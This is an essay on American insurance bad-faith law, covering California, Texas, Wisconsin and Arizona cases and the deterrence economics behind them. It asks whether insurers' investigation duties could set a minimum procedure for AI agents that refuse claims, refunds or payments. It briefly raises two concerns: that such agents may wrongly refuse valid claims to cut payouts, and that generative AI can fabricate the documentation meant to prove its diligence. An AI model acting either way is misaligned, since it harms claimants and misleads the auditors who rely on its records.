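# Insurance bad-faith law as a standard for how carefully AI agents must deliberate

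## Insurance bad faith and the question it raises for AI agents

In American law, an insurer acts in bad faith when it refuses, delays or handles a claim unreasonably, and it can then owe more than the policy benefit. The doctrine addresses a conflict of interest, since the insurer decides whether a claim is valid and must pay it if it is. The claimant depends on that decision, often in the weeks after a fire, an illness or a car crash. Businesses have begun to hand similar decisions to AI systems, so the doctrine, which developed from disputes over fire policies and traffic accidents, may be useful to the people who design and regulate those systems.

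An insurer sells a policy, a contract that promises money if a stated kind of loss occurs, in return for regular payments. The buyer is the policyholder, whom courts usually call the insured. An adjuster investigates the loss for the insurer and recommends or decides what the insurer should pay. Policyholders make first-party claims on their own policies, such as a shop owner asking a fire insurer to pay for a burnt shop. A third-party claim comes from an injured outsider. The policyholder's liability insurer then defends the lawsuit and pays what the policyholder owes, up to the policy limit. The insurer usually controls whether to settle.

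Bad-faith claims are based on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a promise that the law reads into every contract. Under it, neither side may deprive the other of the contract's benefits. An insurer that breaks this promise may commit a breach of contract, a tort (a civil wrong that exists independently of what the parties agreed), or both. The distinction affects the damages available. Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where performance would have put them, which for an unpaid claim usually means little more than the claim itself. Tort damages cover all the harm the wrong caused, whether or not it was foreseeable. They can include compensation for mental suffering, and a tort can also make punitive damages available, which go beyond compensation to punish the wrongdoer and deter others.

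### What an insurer gains by refusing

Suppose an insurer owes a policyholder $10,000 and refuses to pay. Most people give up or never learn that the refusal was wrong, and only 20% sue and win. If the court then orders the insurer to pay only what it owed all along, refusing costs the insurer an average of $2,000 (0.2 × $10,000), which is $8,000 less than paying the claim. In *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, an essay on automated claims handling, Schwarcz (2026) calls this a "one-sided gamble" because the insurer may get to keep the money and at worst pays what it already owed.

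To remove the gain, the average cost of refusing has to rise to $10,000. With a 20% chance of liability, damages must be $10,000 ÷ 0.2 = $50,000, ignoring legal fees and interest. That is five times the claim, or $40,000 on top of the original debt. Economists call this the multiplier principle: the ideal penalty equals the harm divided by the probability of punishment. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) use it to argue that, for purposes of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

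The 20% is an invented figure, and the true one is hard to find, but health insurance offers a rough guide. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, a survey of plans sold on the exchanges set up under the Affordable Care Act, consumers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers upheld their original decision in 66% of those appeals. Appeals therefore overturned at most about one denial in 300. This rate can't be used as the probability in the formula, because an appeal is not a lawsuit and many of the denials were presumably correct, but the low appeal rate suggests that an insurer can expect most denials to go unchallenged.

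Schwarcz considers but finds weak the objection that competition might discipline insurers instead, if buyers avoided companies with a reputation for refusing claims. Buyers know very little about claims practices when they choose a policy, and in practice they cannot buy a contractual promise of fair handling. After a refusal, they often lack the expertise to judge whether it was justified.

The arithmetic above assumes that the chance of liability stays at 20% however the insurer behaves. In most legal systems, however, worse conduct is more likely to be punished. An insurer that flatly refuses an obviously valid claim runs a greater risk of liability than one that slightly reduces a repair estimate. Behaving better therefore reduces both the damages an insurer might owe and its chance of owing them. Because smaller penalties can then deter just as well, *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell,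 1999) concludes that the full damages multiplier is almost never strictly necessary.

A fixed multiplier can also lead insurers to pay claims that are probably invalid. Suppose a $10,000 claim has a 40% chance of being valid, the claimant is certain to sue if refused, and courts always reach the right answer. If every wrongful refusal costs the insurer $50,000, refusing this claim costs $20,000 on average, so paying it is cheaper. Tennyson and Warfel (2009) warn of a similar effect in *The Law and Economics of First-Party Insurance Bad Faith Liability*. They argue that large awards, the strongest deterrent to bad faith, may also encourage fraudulent claims and discourage rigorous investigation. Whether liability has changed what insurers do is an empirical question.

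One solution is to impose heavy damages only for unreasonable conduct, not for honest mistakes. Craswell points out that if the law sets the right standard of conduct and courts apply it without error, even an enormous penalty does no harm, because anyone who complies pays nothing. Real courts make errors, so this holds only roughly. But it explains why courts in bad-faith cases cannot consider only whether the insurer's decision was wrong. To punish only unreasonable refusals, a court also needs to know what the insurer did before it refused.

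### Three California cases

The modern doctrine took shape in three California decisions. In the Supreme Court of California's *Comunale v. Traders & General Ins. Co.* (1958), truck driver Percy Sloan had hit two pedestrians, a husband and wife, and his insurer wrongly told him that his policy did not cover the accident. During the trial, the couple offered to settle for $4,000. Sloan's policy covered up to $10,000 per person, but the insurer refused, and the jury awarded the husband $25,000. The court held the insurer liable for the entire judgment, including the amount above the policy limit. It reasoned that the limit caps what an insurer pays when it performs the contract, not the damages it owes for breaking it. The opinion also supplied the rule of equal consideration, under which an insurer deciding whether to settle must give the insured's interest "at least as much consideration"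 as its own.

Nine years later, the Supreme Court of California's *Crisci v. Security Ins. Co.* (1967) showed the harm an insurer can cause by neglecting that rule. Rosina Crisci owned an apartment building, where a tenant fell through a broken stair and developed a severe psychosis. Crisci had $10,000 of cover. Her insurer rejected a settlement at $10,000 and another at $9,000, towards which Crisci offered $2,500 of her own money. The jury awarded $101,000. The insurer paid its $10,000 and left Crisci, a 70-year-old widow, to pay the other $91,000. She became indigent and attempted suicide. The court upheld a judgment requiring the insurer to pay the $91,000 plus $25,000 for her mental suffering.

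Suppose the tenant had an even chance of winning $101,000 at trial. The insurer's loss was capped at $10,000, so a trial would cost it $5,000 on average, less than a $9,000 settlement. The same trial would cost Crisci $45,500 on average, which creates a conflict of interest between them. In *Crisci*, the Supreme Court of California asked whether a prudent insurer without policy limits would have accepted the offer. Such an insurer would bear both losses, an average of $50,500, and would therefore settle.

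In the actual case, the insurer lost because of evidence about its own reasoning. Its lawyer and its claims manager both believed that a jury would probably blame the fall for the psychosis and, if so, would award at least $100,000. The company nevertheless valued that possibility at nothing because it assumed jurors would believe all of its psychiatrists and none of the tenant's. Without requiring proof of dishonesty, the court held the company liable because it knew of a considerable risk and gave less weight to Crisci's finances than to its own.

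Both of those disputes concerned outsiders' claims, but the Supreme Court of California's *Gruenberg v. Aetna Ins. Co.* (1973) extended the duty to a policyholder's own claim. After a fire at Jerome Gruenberg's Los Angeles restaurant, an adjuster working for his insurers told an arson investigator that Gruenberg had too much insurance. Prosecutors charged him with arson. While the charges were pending, the insurers' lawyers demanded that he answer questions under oath, and when he stayed away on his attorney's advice, the insurers denied the claim. After a magistrate dismissed the charges, Gruenberg offered to answer, but the insurers still refused to pay.

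The court ruled only that these allegations, if proved, could support a tort claim. It treated the handling of outsiders' claims and of policyholders' own claims as two aspects of a single duty. Justice Roth dissented. He reasoned that a liability insurer takes over the policyholder's defence, which limits what the policyholder can do, whereas a fire insurer does not. He also thought these insurers had made only the inquiries that any prudent company would make. The disagreement still matters to anyone who wants to extend the duty, because a contract and an unreasonable refusal are enough under the majority's reasoning, while the dissent's would require actual control over the other party's affairs. Courts have since specified what an insurer must investigate before it refuses a claim.

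### AI agents and the people on the other side

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps toward a goal someone has set for it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a language model breaks the goal into smaller tasks, stores and retrieves information as it works, and uses other software to search, read company records or make a payment, with limited human involvement. The principal is the party the agent acts for. The counterparty is the party on the other side, whose interests the agent's decision can harm. An adverse decision is one that refuses, cuts or delays something the counterparty claims.

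Three invented cases show the range:

- A retailer's refund agent receives a message from a customer whose $90 kettle arrived broken. It checks the order and the photograph, then approves or refuses the refund.
- An insurer's claims agent reads a policyholder's report of water damage, compares it with the policy, estimates the repair and drafts a letter that pays part of the claim.
- A company's negotiating agent answers a freelance designer who is owed $3,000, disputes the quality of the work and offers $1,800.

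Insurers already automate some claims decisions. Schwarcz cites the insurer Lemonade, which reported that software alone handled roughly 55% of its claims approvals by the end of 2025. Property and car insurers generally say that trained people still make the decisions that go against policyholders, but they disclose little that outsiders could use to confirm this.

The retailer can make the same gamble as the insurer, with smaller sums. If one customer in twenty persists and recovers the $90, refusing a valid refund costs the retailer $4.50 on average. An agent instructed only to keep refunds low has a strong reason to refuse. Under the multiplier, damages would be $1,800, but few lawyers would take a case for that amount, and the customer would first have to discover that the refusal was wrong. Damages alone therefore seem a weak remedy for small decisions that software makes in bulk. A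 duty to follow a decent procedure might work better, because someone can inspect the procedure across thousands of decisions at once.

Such a duty would have to bind the principal. Lawyers use "agent" for a person who agrees to act for another. Kolt notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, at least "at present". *Gruenberg* also supports placing the duty on the principal. The court let the claim against the insurers proceed but dismissed the adjusting firm and the law firm, because they were not parties to the policies and so owed no duty under the implied covenant. By analogy, the retailer or the insurer would owe the duty and would meet it through the AI agent's procedure.

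The analogy fits some of the three cases better than others. The claims agent falls within existing law, since the insurer owes its duty whatever tools it uses. The kettle buyer and the designer each have a contract, and with it an implied covenant, but neither bought protection against disaster. The Supreme Court of California relied on that feature of insurance in *Crisci* when it allowed damages for mental suffering, reasoning that people buy insurance for peace of mind and not for commercial advantage. An agent that haggles with a stranger over a first purchase has no contract on which to base such a duty.

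Schwarcz comes nearest to proposing such a standard. Schwarcz distinguishes substantive bad faith, or fault in the coverage decision, from procedural bad faith, or fault in how the insurer handled the claim, and argues that courts should treat heavily automated denials without meaningful human oversight as powerful evidence of the procedural kind. But the proposal covers only insurance, and its safeguard is a human reviewer. A standard for what the software's own procedure must contain, applied to retailers and negotiators as well as insurers, would extend existing law by analogy.

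One question is whether the duties that American law places on insurers could set a minimum procedure for an AI agent to complete before it issues an adverse decision. Another is whether a court, a regulator or an auditor could tell if the agent had actually completed it. The second may be harder to answer because, as Schwarcz observes of rules that require documentation, generative AI can produce the documentation itself.

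## What courts require of a reasonable investigation

An insurer must investigate a claim before refusing it, and courts have worked out what that means by examining, in individual refusals, which records the adjuster read, whom the adjuster called, and where the stated reason for refusing came from. The leading opinions are again from California, with an important one from Texas. These courts require more than a fair reading of the documents the insurer happens to receive, though the California Supreme Court has declined to specify how much more.

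### Searching for evidence that supports the claim

The dispute in the California Supreme Court's *Egan v. Mutual of Omaha Ins. Co.* (1979) was over whether Michael Egan had an accidental injury or an illness. His disability policy paid $200 a month for life if an accidental injury totally disabled him, but for only three months if he had an illness that did not confine him to his home. Egan injured his back at work in May 1970 and had surgery the following February. Two adjusters then read the hospital's records and his workers' compensation files, which included letters from two doctors. The surgeon described a probable disc disease that had culminated in "a specific incident" at work. The second doctor attributed half of Egan's complaints to the work injury and half to arthritis. The adjusters contacted neither doctor. They reclassified the injury as an illness, and one of them took Egan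 a cheque for his medical costs and three months' benefits.

The letters contained support for both sides, so speaking with the surgeon could have made a difference, and trial testimony established that adjusters would ordinarily try to do so. Months earlier, Egan had also offered to see any doctor the company chose, and there was evidence that the claims manager only laughed.

The court held that an insurer can breach its duty by failing to investigate a claim properly, rejecting Mutual's argument that a breach requires refusing a claim while knowing there is no reasonable basis for doing so. To protect the peace of mind that the court had stressed in *Crisci*, an insurer must "fully inquire into possible bases that might support the insured's claim". Nobody disputed how little Mutual had done, so the trial judge had been right to tell the jury that the company was in breach. The court upheld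 $123,600 in compensation, of which $78,000 was for emotional distress, and reversed an award of $5 million in punitive damages. It agreed, however, that Mutual could owe punitive damages for its adjusters' conduct, because employees who decide claims with little or no supervision are in effect making company policy, whatever their rank.

The rule is one-sided, requiring the insurer to look for support for the claim and not just for facts, because the insurer has little incentive to do so itself. Calling the surgeon would have cost Mutual a few dollars. The answer would have changed nothing for Mutual if the surgeon had called the condition an illness, and would have obliged it to pay $200 a month for life if the surgeon had called it an injury. Lawsuits aside, an insurer that considers only its own money has no reason to make such a call.

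In *Mariscal v. Old Republic Life Ins. Co.* (1996), a California Court of Appeal case, the insurer collected a fair number of documents but still failed its duty to investigate reasonably. Paulino Mariscal, who had accidental death insurance and a history of heart disease, drove off a highway into a 50-foot ravine and died two days later. On the death certificate, his doctor listed heart failure as the immediate cause and brain trauma as a contributing condition. On the insurer's own form, the same doctor wrote that the death was "due to accident" and underlined it. Old Republic hired an outside company to gather documents, then told Mariscal's widow that he had died of an illness.

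At least four people had dealt with Mariscal at the roadside, including a fire officer and a paramedic, and their accounts suggested that Mariscal had not had a heart attack before the crash. Old Republic did not speak to any of them or to the doctor. Its adjuster did not understand medical terms, yet the company did not have a doctor of its own read the records. The company argued that it had obtained every document on the cause of death, and that doctors are notoriously hard to reach by telephone. The court agreed that the difficulty of reaching doctors was a "universal truth" but did not accept it as an excuse. It upheld $250,000 in tort damages on a policy benefit of $46,642.

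The adjuster also investigated the wrong question. She recommended denying the claim on the theory that Mariscal had a heart attack at the wheel, but the cause of the crash was irrelevant under this policy. Coverage depended on whether injuries from the crash led to his death, and the hospital's discharge summary listed the accident and a brain contusion first. Investigating the heart-attack theory more diligently would not have fixed this error.

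The court in *Mariscal* said an insurer must "diligently search" for evidence that supports the claim, and California's standard jury instructions now use almost the same words. Cohen and McKeon (2015), in *The carrier's duty to investigate*, point out that this is the only one of an insurer's duties that has its own bad-faith instruction. Both are lawyers for policyholders, as is Pasich, who describes a broader, affirmative duty to try to help the insured establish coverage. Pasich probably overstates the duty. The court in *Mariscal* objected to an insurer looking only for evidence against the claim, and an insurer that looks for evidence on both sides meets that objection. Courts also allow an insurer to test the favourable evidence it finds, as the next case shows.

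### A refusal without a medical basis

The California Supreme Court's *Wilson v. 21st Century Ins* (2007) concerns how Reagan Wilson's own insurer responded after a drunk driver turned left in front of her car in November 2000. Wilson, a 21-year-old student, had bruises, an injured wrist and a sore neck. A limited X-ray a few days later looked normal, and a doctor prescribed physical therapy. The pain continued, and in January 2001 she saw an orthopaedist, Edward Southern, who ordered new X-rays and found degenerative changes in her neck. Southern wrote that these were unusual for her age and "almost certainly due to the history of trauma". An MRI scan then showed bulges of 2 millimetres or less in three discs.

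The drunk driver had only $15,000 of liability cover. Wilson's policy included $100,000 of underinsured motorist cover, which pays when the driver at fault carries too little insurance. After collecting the $15,000, she could claim up to $85,000 more. Her attorney, Donald Hall, demanded that sum in June 2001 and enclosed the medical reports. Her medical bills so far came to $4,275, and the demand was based mainly on the prospect that, at her age, she would live with a damaged neck for decades.

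Paul Le, the claims examiner, discussed the demand with Hall by telephone on July 6. When Le asked for any further medical records, Hall said he had none but referred him to Southern's report. Le also asked why Wilson was in Australia if her injury was so severe. Three days later he wrote a memo recommending refusal, and his superior approved it with the comment that the injuries were "really just" to soft tissue. Le had not contacted Southern or any other medical practitioner. On July 17 he sent Hall a letter refusing the demand, on the ground that the other driver's $15,000, plus $5,000 from the medical payments part of Wilson's policy, fully compensated her.

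The court compared the grounds in Le's memo and letter with the material he had in front of him:

| What Le wrote | What the file contained |
|---|---|
| Wilson had a pre-existing degenerative disc disease. | No medical report contained that diagnosis. Southern had attributed the changes to the crash. |
| The crash was unlikely to have produced the disc bulge. | No doctor had expressed that opinion. |
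| "The X-rays" were normal. | The first set was normal. The second was not. |
| Wilson was on vacation in Australia, so her pain could not be severe. | Hall's letter stated that she was studying there and still in regular pain. |

21st Century maintained its refusal for two years. Wilson began arbitration, and in June 2002 a surgeon recommended fusing part of her spine. When the company learned of the recommendation, it finally hired its own doctors. Its orthopaedic surgeon reported in June 2003 that the crash had injured her discs. A new examiner promptly re-evaluated the claim, and the company paid the $85,000 on July 23, 2003.

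Wilson sued over the delay. The trial court granted the insurer summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no disputed fact needs a jury. The Supreme Court ruled five to two that the case should go to a jury, because a jury could reasonably find that the company had acted in bad faith. The court did not make that finding itself.

The majority added that 21st Century did not have to accept Southern's opinion. An insurer with honest doubts could have asked Southern to re-examine Wilson or explain his findings, had a physician review all the records, or, if necessary, had other doctors examine her, as 21st Century eventually did. But it could not disregard the only medical opinion on causation in the file and substitute a diagnosis that no doctor had made. The company replied that it had asked Hall for more information and that he had sent nothing. The court thought a jury could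 discount this, because willingness to receive new evidence does not excuse ignoring the evidence already in the file.

### How much investigation is enough

The Court of Appeal had tried to set a rule that when a claim depends on a medical evaluation, an insurer breaches its duty unless it has a doctor examine the insured or at least consults her treating doctor. 21st Century objected that this would require examinations in cases that did not need them. The Supreme Court agreed that a general rule on the amount or type of investigation would be difficult to state, because the test is whether the insurer behaved reasonably in all the circumstances. Sometimes the claimant's own records reveal an indisputably reasonable ground for denying the claim, and the insurer can deny it without investigating further.

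This is a little hard to reconcile with *Egan*, where the trial judge had applied much the same rule that the Court of Appeal later proposed, and the Supreme Court had upheld the result. The two decisions are consistent if *Egan* is read as a ruling on its facts, since Mutual's adjusters had conflicting letters and a surgeon they could ask, but consulted no one.

Justice Chin, dissenting in *Wilson*, thought the insurer had behaved sensibly. The first X-ray was normal, the bills were low, Wilson had gone backpacking in Europe, and her own doctors later disagreed about whether she needed surgery. The doctors' disagreement is weak support, since it arose in 2002, after the refusal, and the 2001 demand had not depended on surgery. Chin also worried that premiums would rise for everyone if insurers had to hire doctors to protect themselves from lawsuits. That is a fair worry about routine examinations,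 but less so about asking Southern a question, the first step on the majority's list.

A flexible test has another drawback, which Justice Hecht of the Texas Supreme Court described ten years earlier. He argued that companies and individuals are entitled to know in advance what the law requires of them, and that they cannot know this if a tort has no defined limits. Courts have since given insurers many examples of inadequate investigation but no safe harbour (a set of steps that guarantees protection).

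### Experts chosen for their answers

Hiring an expert is one of the steps the court recommended in *Wilson*, but an insurer can hire an expert whose answer it already knows. The Texas Supreme Court considered this possibility in *State Farm Lloyds v. Nicolau* (1997), the case in which Hecht dissented.

The Nicolaus' house in Corpus Christi had been cracking since 1984. Their policy covered foundation movement only if a plumbing leak caused it. Tests eventually found a leak, and the couple's engineers reported in March 1990 that the water might have run along the pipe trenches and lifted the back of the house. State Farm got a second opinion from Haag Engineering. Two Haag engineers visited the house but did not see the leaking pipe or take soil samples. They concluded that the leak had not significantly affected the foundation, and State Farm refused the couple's claim for $102,200. The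 couple then hired a third firm, which took soil samples and found widespread wet soil. State Farm sent these results to the same two Haag engineers, who stood by their opinion, apparently without further tests, and State Farm refused the claim again.

At trial, State Farm's claims superintendent admitted that he knew, before he hired Haag, that the firm generally doubted leaks damage foundations. The Nicolaus' repair contractor had read 80 or 90 Haag reports and knew of only two that blamed a leak. As far as the contractor knew, neither of the engineers responsible for those two reports had worked on another such case.

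The court voted five to four to uphold the jury's finding of bad faith. It held that an expert's report does not automatically protect an insurer if there is evidence that the expert did not prepare it objectively or that the insurer was unreasonable to rely on it. The jury could infer that State Farm's reliance on Haag was a pretext. The majority conceded that, as the trier of fact, it might well have decided for State Farm. It also cautioned that merely knowing an expert's general views is not necessarily a sign of bad faith.

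That caution matters because the contractor's count doesn't show bias by itself. If leaks rarely move foundations, an honest engineer would also blame them in only two reports out of 80. Showing bias would require knowing how often other engineers blamed leaks in similar houses. The missing tests are better evidence, and so is State Farm's response to the soil samples. The samples contradicted its expert, and State Farm asked only that expert to interpret them.

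Hecht had a good answer to the Nicolaus' advisers, who criticised Haag for not taking soil samples or checking for leaks. They had done neither themselves during the five years in which they blamed drought and trees. Hecht also complained that under the majority's approach, a policyholder needs only a witness willing to call the insurer unreasonable, and such witnesses are easy to find.

In 2026, a California court came close to basing a decision on an expert's ties to an insurer. Levon Nargizyan noticed in June 2020 that his kitchen tiles were warm and found hot water spraying from a pipe in the crawl space below, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Judgment reversed in State Farm in continuous leakage case* (2026). State Farm refused the claim under an exclusion for "continuous or repeated" leakage and won summary judgment. The California Court of Appeal reversed that judgment in April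 in *Nargizyan v. State Farm General Insurance Company* (2026). Its opinion originally mentioned Nargizyan's argument that State Farm had hired the same forensic firm more than 3,000 times, and it referred to "a biased expert", but the court later removed that passage.

A month later, in its *Order Modifying Opinion and Certifying Opinion for Publication* (2026), the court removed both passages without giving a reason and replaced the second with "ignoring available evidence". The opinion still holds that a jury could find State Farm had not looked hard enough into how long the pipe had probably been leaking, and had ignored evidence and other theories of how the hole formed. The same evidence could also support punitive damages. The order made the opinion citable as precedent. In July, State Farm's lawyers, Musick, Peeler & Garrett, asked the state's Supreme Court to undo that in their *Request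 for Depublication of Opinion* (2026).

### What the insurer knew, and what it could have known

In June 2003, 21st Century's own surgeon confirmed that Southern had been right, but this did not by itself make the 2001 refusal unreasonable. Courts judge an insurer on the information available when it decided, and both sides in *Wilson* accepted that the claim depended on what the company did up to July 2001. Cohen and McKeon write that an insurer is not responsible for missing a fact that it could not legitimately have learned at the time.

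However, "available" information includes what an insurer could reasonably obtain, as well as what is already in its file. In *Mariscal*, the California Court of Appeal asked whether the insurer had considered everything "reasonably available to it", which included the accounts of witnesses it had never called. Pasich cites a later California decision that treats an insurer as knowing whatever a proper investigation would have uncovered, so an insurer can't protect itself by failing to investigate.

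Later discoveries can help show what an earlier inquiry would have found. During the *Nicolau* trial, new plumbing tests revealed a second large leak under the house. State Farm asked for a new trial, but the Texas Supreme Court refused, partly because the discovery suggested that the testing State Farm had skipped might well have proved the claim.

Reasons that an insurer thinks of afterwards raise a similar problem. By the time *Wilson* reached the California Supreme Court, 21st Century was defending its refusal with Wilson's low medical bills and her backpacking in Europe, neither of which Le had cited. The court noted the omission, but it also explained why the bills would have been a poor reason even in 2001. It did not bar late reasons altogether. Le had cited Australia, but the court thought a jury could see that reason as "a pretext or rationalization".

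### When a thin investigation was enough

Some claims fail whatever an investigator might find. Dykema's *Insurance Bad Faith Report, July 2026* summarises an Eighth Circuit decision about a long-term care policy from Unum. The policy contained an existing-loss provision, and the court found that its plain language ruled out coverage. Unum therefore had a reasonable basis for refusing the claim, and any failure to investigate was legally irrelevant. According to Justia's *State Farm Fire and Casualty Company v. Brechbill*, Alabama's Supreme Court also overturned a verdict for a homeowner where State Farm had an arguable reason at the time it refused the claim. But State Farm had reviewed the evidence repeatedly in that case, so its investigation was not thin.

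The Unum result is easy to accept if the policy's wording settles the claim, because a telephone call can't change an exclusion. It is harder to accept where the refusal depends on facts, since an insurer that has not investigated may not know whether its reason is good. States differ on whether a reasonable ground for refusal excuses a careless inquiry.

An insurer may also be unable to get the information it needs. Carlton Fields' *Divided Ninth Circuit finds claimant failure to provide medical records insulates insurer* describes a case against Geico in which an injured person demanded a settlement by a deadline without supplying medical records. The majority held that Geico had acted reasonably. Judge Friedland dissented, reasoning that the injuries were so grave that the bills would probably exceed the policy limit anyway, and that a jury could have found that Geico had other ways to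 investigate. In *Wilson*, by contrast, the insurer already had the crucial opinion.

Finally, the policyholder has to prove that the investigation was inadequate. A restaurant company whose property suffered heavy damage in Tropical Storm Hilary lost its bad-faith claim against State Farm in March 2026 because it presented no evidence of this. Eyerly notes in *Insurer Dispenses with Bad Faith Claim on Summary Judgment* (2026) that the company had apparently not hired an expert on claims handling. Expert witnesses cost money, even if they are as easy to find as Hecht thought, and a policyholder with a small claim may not be able to afford one.

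### Six duties

Courts ask one question, whether the insurer acted reasonably. Their answers can be interpreted as imposing six duties, though courts do not usually list them this way.

1. Seek evidence that supports the claim. The insurer has to do the searching. Pasich cites a California ruling that it must make reasonable efforts to obtain relevant records and cannot leave the inquiry to the insured. The effort must also be genuine. Cohen and McKeon give the example of an insurer that trains adjusters to try a policyholder three times but lets them log all three attempts within an hour.

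2. Face contrary evidence. An insurer may reject an opinion that favours the claimant, but it has to engage with it first. Consulting one expert and ignoring the policyholder's is not enough.

3. Use competent expertise. An adjuster who cannot interpret a medical record has to ask someone who can. The expert must look at the facts that matter, such as the pipe and the soil, and the insurer must not choose an expert for the answer. Pasich quotes a California decision that sends a claim of biased investigation to the jury if, among other things, the insurer selected its experts dishonestly or the experts themselves were unreasonable.

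4. Rest the reasons on the file. Each ground for refusal should trace back to something the insurer had in front of it when it refused. Le's diagnosis of a pre-existing disease failed this test.

5. Match the effort to the stakes. This duty has the least direct support. It follows from judging conduct in all the circumstances, and no court in these cases offers a formula. But suppose a physician's review of Wilson's records would have cost $500. If the loss at stake is her $85,000, and the insurer gets no credit for keeping money that it owes, then the review was worth buying if it had more than about a 0.6% chance of showing that her claim was valid ($500 ÷ $85,000). For a $90 claim, the same review would cost more than the claim itself.

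6. Reconsider when new facts arrive. An insurer that learns of evidence for coverage has to reopen the claim, and sending that evidence back to the expert it contradicts may not be enough. The duty continues even after the policyholder sues. In a 1985 case that Pasich describes, an insurer argued that a lawsuit should end its duty to investigate. The California Supreme Court rejected the idea because insurers would then have a reason to provoke early lawsuits and put off serious investigation until afterwards.

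## Whether a careless investigation is enough for liability

An insurer can neglect these duties without owing damages for bad faith. In most states the policyholder must also prove that the insurer knew it was acting without a reasonable basis, or recklessly ignored that possibility. The policyholder must usually show that the refusal was wrong as well. A standard for AI agents would have to address both requirements, because software may have no state of mind to prove, and a careless agent will often refuse claims that should have been refused anyway.

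### What the insurer must know

Most courts that allow these suits use a test from the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *Anderson v. Continental Ins. Co.* (1978). Jacob Anderson and his wife came home in November 1975 to find oil and smoke residue on their walls, furniture and clothes, apparently from the furnace. They put the damage at $4,611.77 and sent a sworn statement of their losses to the company adjusting the claim, which returned it. They then contacted the insurer's head office in New York, where a senior vice president eventually referred them to the same manager who had returned the statement. The insurer returned it again.

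The trial court dismissed the policyholders' bad-faith claim after the insurer argued that Wisconsin recognised no such claim. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin recognised it, but required a policyholder to show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for denying benefits and either knew this or recklessly disregarded it.

Bad faith requires knowledge or recklessness, so carelessness alone is not enough. An adjuster who overlooks a plumber's report attached to a long email has been careless. If the adjuster notices the report and refuses the claim without opening it, a court could call that reckless. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin wrote that bad faith "cannot be unintentional", but this overstates the court's own test, because an adjuster can be reckless without intending to cheat anyone.

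The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes restatements of American law that courts often follow. *Bad-Faith Performance of First-Party Insurance Contract*, its 2023 draft section on torts, builds on *Anderson*. Under the draft, an insurer is liable if its "claims processing" lacks a reasonable basis, it "knew of the lack of a reasonable basis or acted in reckless disregard" of it, and this harmed the policyholder. Ordinary negligence is still not enough. But "claims processing" is broader than the denial of benefits, which was the wording in *Anderson*, and includes needlessly slow investigations and unreasonably low offers.

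Some states require less and others more. The institute lists California among the states where the policyholder need only prove that the insurer acted unreasonably. Arkansas formally requires oppressive, dishonest or malicious conduct together with ill will, hatred or a spirit of revenge, though its courts have sometimes found ill will where the institute sees only conduct that had no reasonable basis. *USAA made mistakes but not bad faith, appeals court rules* (Santiago, 2026) describes a dispute over a burned Porsche in which a federal appeals court found no bad faith under Arkansas law, even though the insurer had made mistakes about a barred appraisal clause, misstated "arbitration law" and sent a premature settlement email.

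### Claims that an insurer may reasonably dispute

A claim is fairly debatable if the insurer had a reasonable basis, in fact or in law, for disputing it. The American Law Institute regards "fairly debatable" as another way of saying that the insurer had a reasonable basis, though lawyers often call it a defence. On that view, the policyholder has to prove that the insurer had no reasonable basis.

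Courts disagree about how debatable coverage must be to protect an insurer from bad-faith liability. In 1982 Alabama's Supreme Court held that a bad-faith claim ordinarily fails if the evidence on coverage conflicts enough to need a jury. Rhode Island's Supreme Court abandoned its similar rule in 2002 as "unworkable and unjust". It pointed out that conflicting accounts from a policyholder and an adjuster create a question for a jury but do not show that the insurer had a reasonable basis for refusing to pay. Otherwise an insurer could protect itself by having its adjuster contradict the policyholder.

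*Anderson* itself offers a way to limit the rule. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin wrote that whether a claim is fairly debatable also depends on whether the insurer properly investigated the facts or "recklessly ignored and disregarded" them.

The Arizona Supreme Court went further in *Zilisch v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance* (2000). A teenage drag racer had hit a car carrying Kimberly Zilisch, killing her fiancé and permanently injuring her eye. She collected $146,500 from the drivers at fault and in December 1991 asked State Farm for the $100,000 limit of her own underinsured motorist coverage. By January 20 two specialists had told State Farm that the injury was permanent, but it waited months for a written report from one of them.

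In July 1992 State Farm's adjuster valued the claim at nothing. The company raised its estimate to between $15,000 and $20,000 in September and to between $55,000 and $75,000 in October. It offered $55,000. Arbitrators then put her total loss at $387,500, and State Farm paid the full $100,000.

A lower court ruled for State Farm, reasoning that its practices and motives were irrelevant if the value of the claim was open to reasonable dispute. The Arizona Supreme Court disagreed. It held that an insurer needs a fairly debatable position to avoid liability, but that one is not always enough, because the insurer must also investigate and evaluate the claim reasonably. The jury had heard that State Farm set arbitrary targets for reducing payouts and that these targets influenced its claims staff's salaries and bonuses. From this evidence and the delay, jurors could conclude that the company had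 acted unreasonably and knew it.

The court was a little unfair to State Farm in saying that its estimate rose without any new information. A superintendent had attended Zilisch's examination under oath in September, seen her injuries, and concluded that the claim was worth more. But he could have met her much earlier, and the evidence about targets does not depend on whether State Farm had new information. A company that instructs an AI agent to keep payouts below a certain figure creates similar evidence, since the instruction is a written record of its target.

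California reaches a similar position through its genuine dispute rule. An insurer that refuses or delays payment because of a genuine disagreement over coverage or value may have broken the contract but has not acted in bad faith. Courts first applied the rule to disputes about what a policy meant and later extended it to factual ones. In *Wilson*, the California Supreme Court warned that the rule does not excuse an insurer from investigating thoroughly and fairly. To win without a trial, the insurer must show beyond reasonable dispute that it reached its position "reasonably and in good faith".

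The court also corrected some earlier opinions that had protected an insurer if its refusal was reasonable "or" rested on a legitimate dispute. That wording suggested a legitimate dispute could excuse an unreasonable refusal. After *Wilson*, a dispute is legitimate only if its basis is reasonable in all the circumstances, so the legitimate-dispute rule adds little to the ordinary test of reasonableness.

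### A poor investigation that reaches the right answer

Suppose an insurer refuses a $10,000 claim for water damage without reading the plumber's report. The policy turns out to exclude that kind of leak, so a proper investigation would have led to the same refusal. If the policyholder can recover nothing, bad-faith law does not enforce good procedure for its own sake.

The American Law Institute would not hold an insurer liable for a careless investigation alone, because a tort requires harm. In its view, even an insurer with a cynical practice of skipping investigations to save money owes nothing on a loss it did not cover. Its example is Lana, whose house burns in mildly suspicious circumstances. Her insurer looks only for evidence of fraud and finds enough to raise a genuine doubt. Lana later proves she was entitled to payment, but she has no bad-faith claim, because a fair investigation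 would have found the same evidence and led to the same initial refusal.

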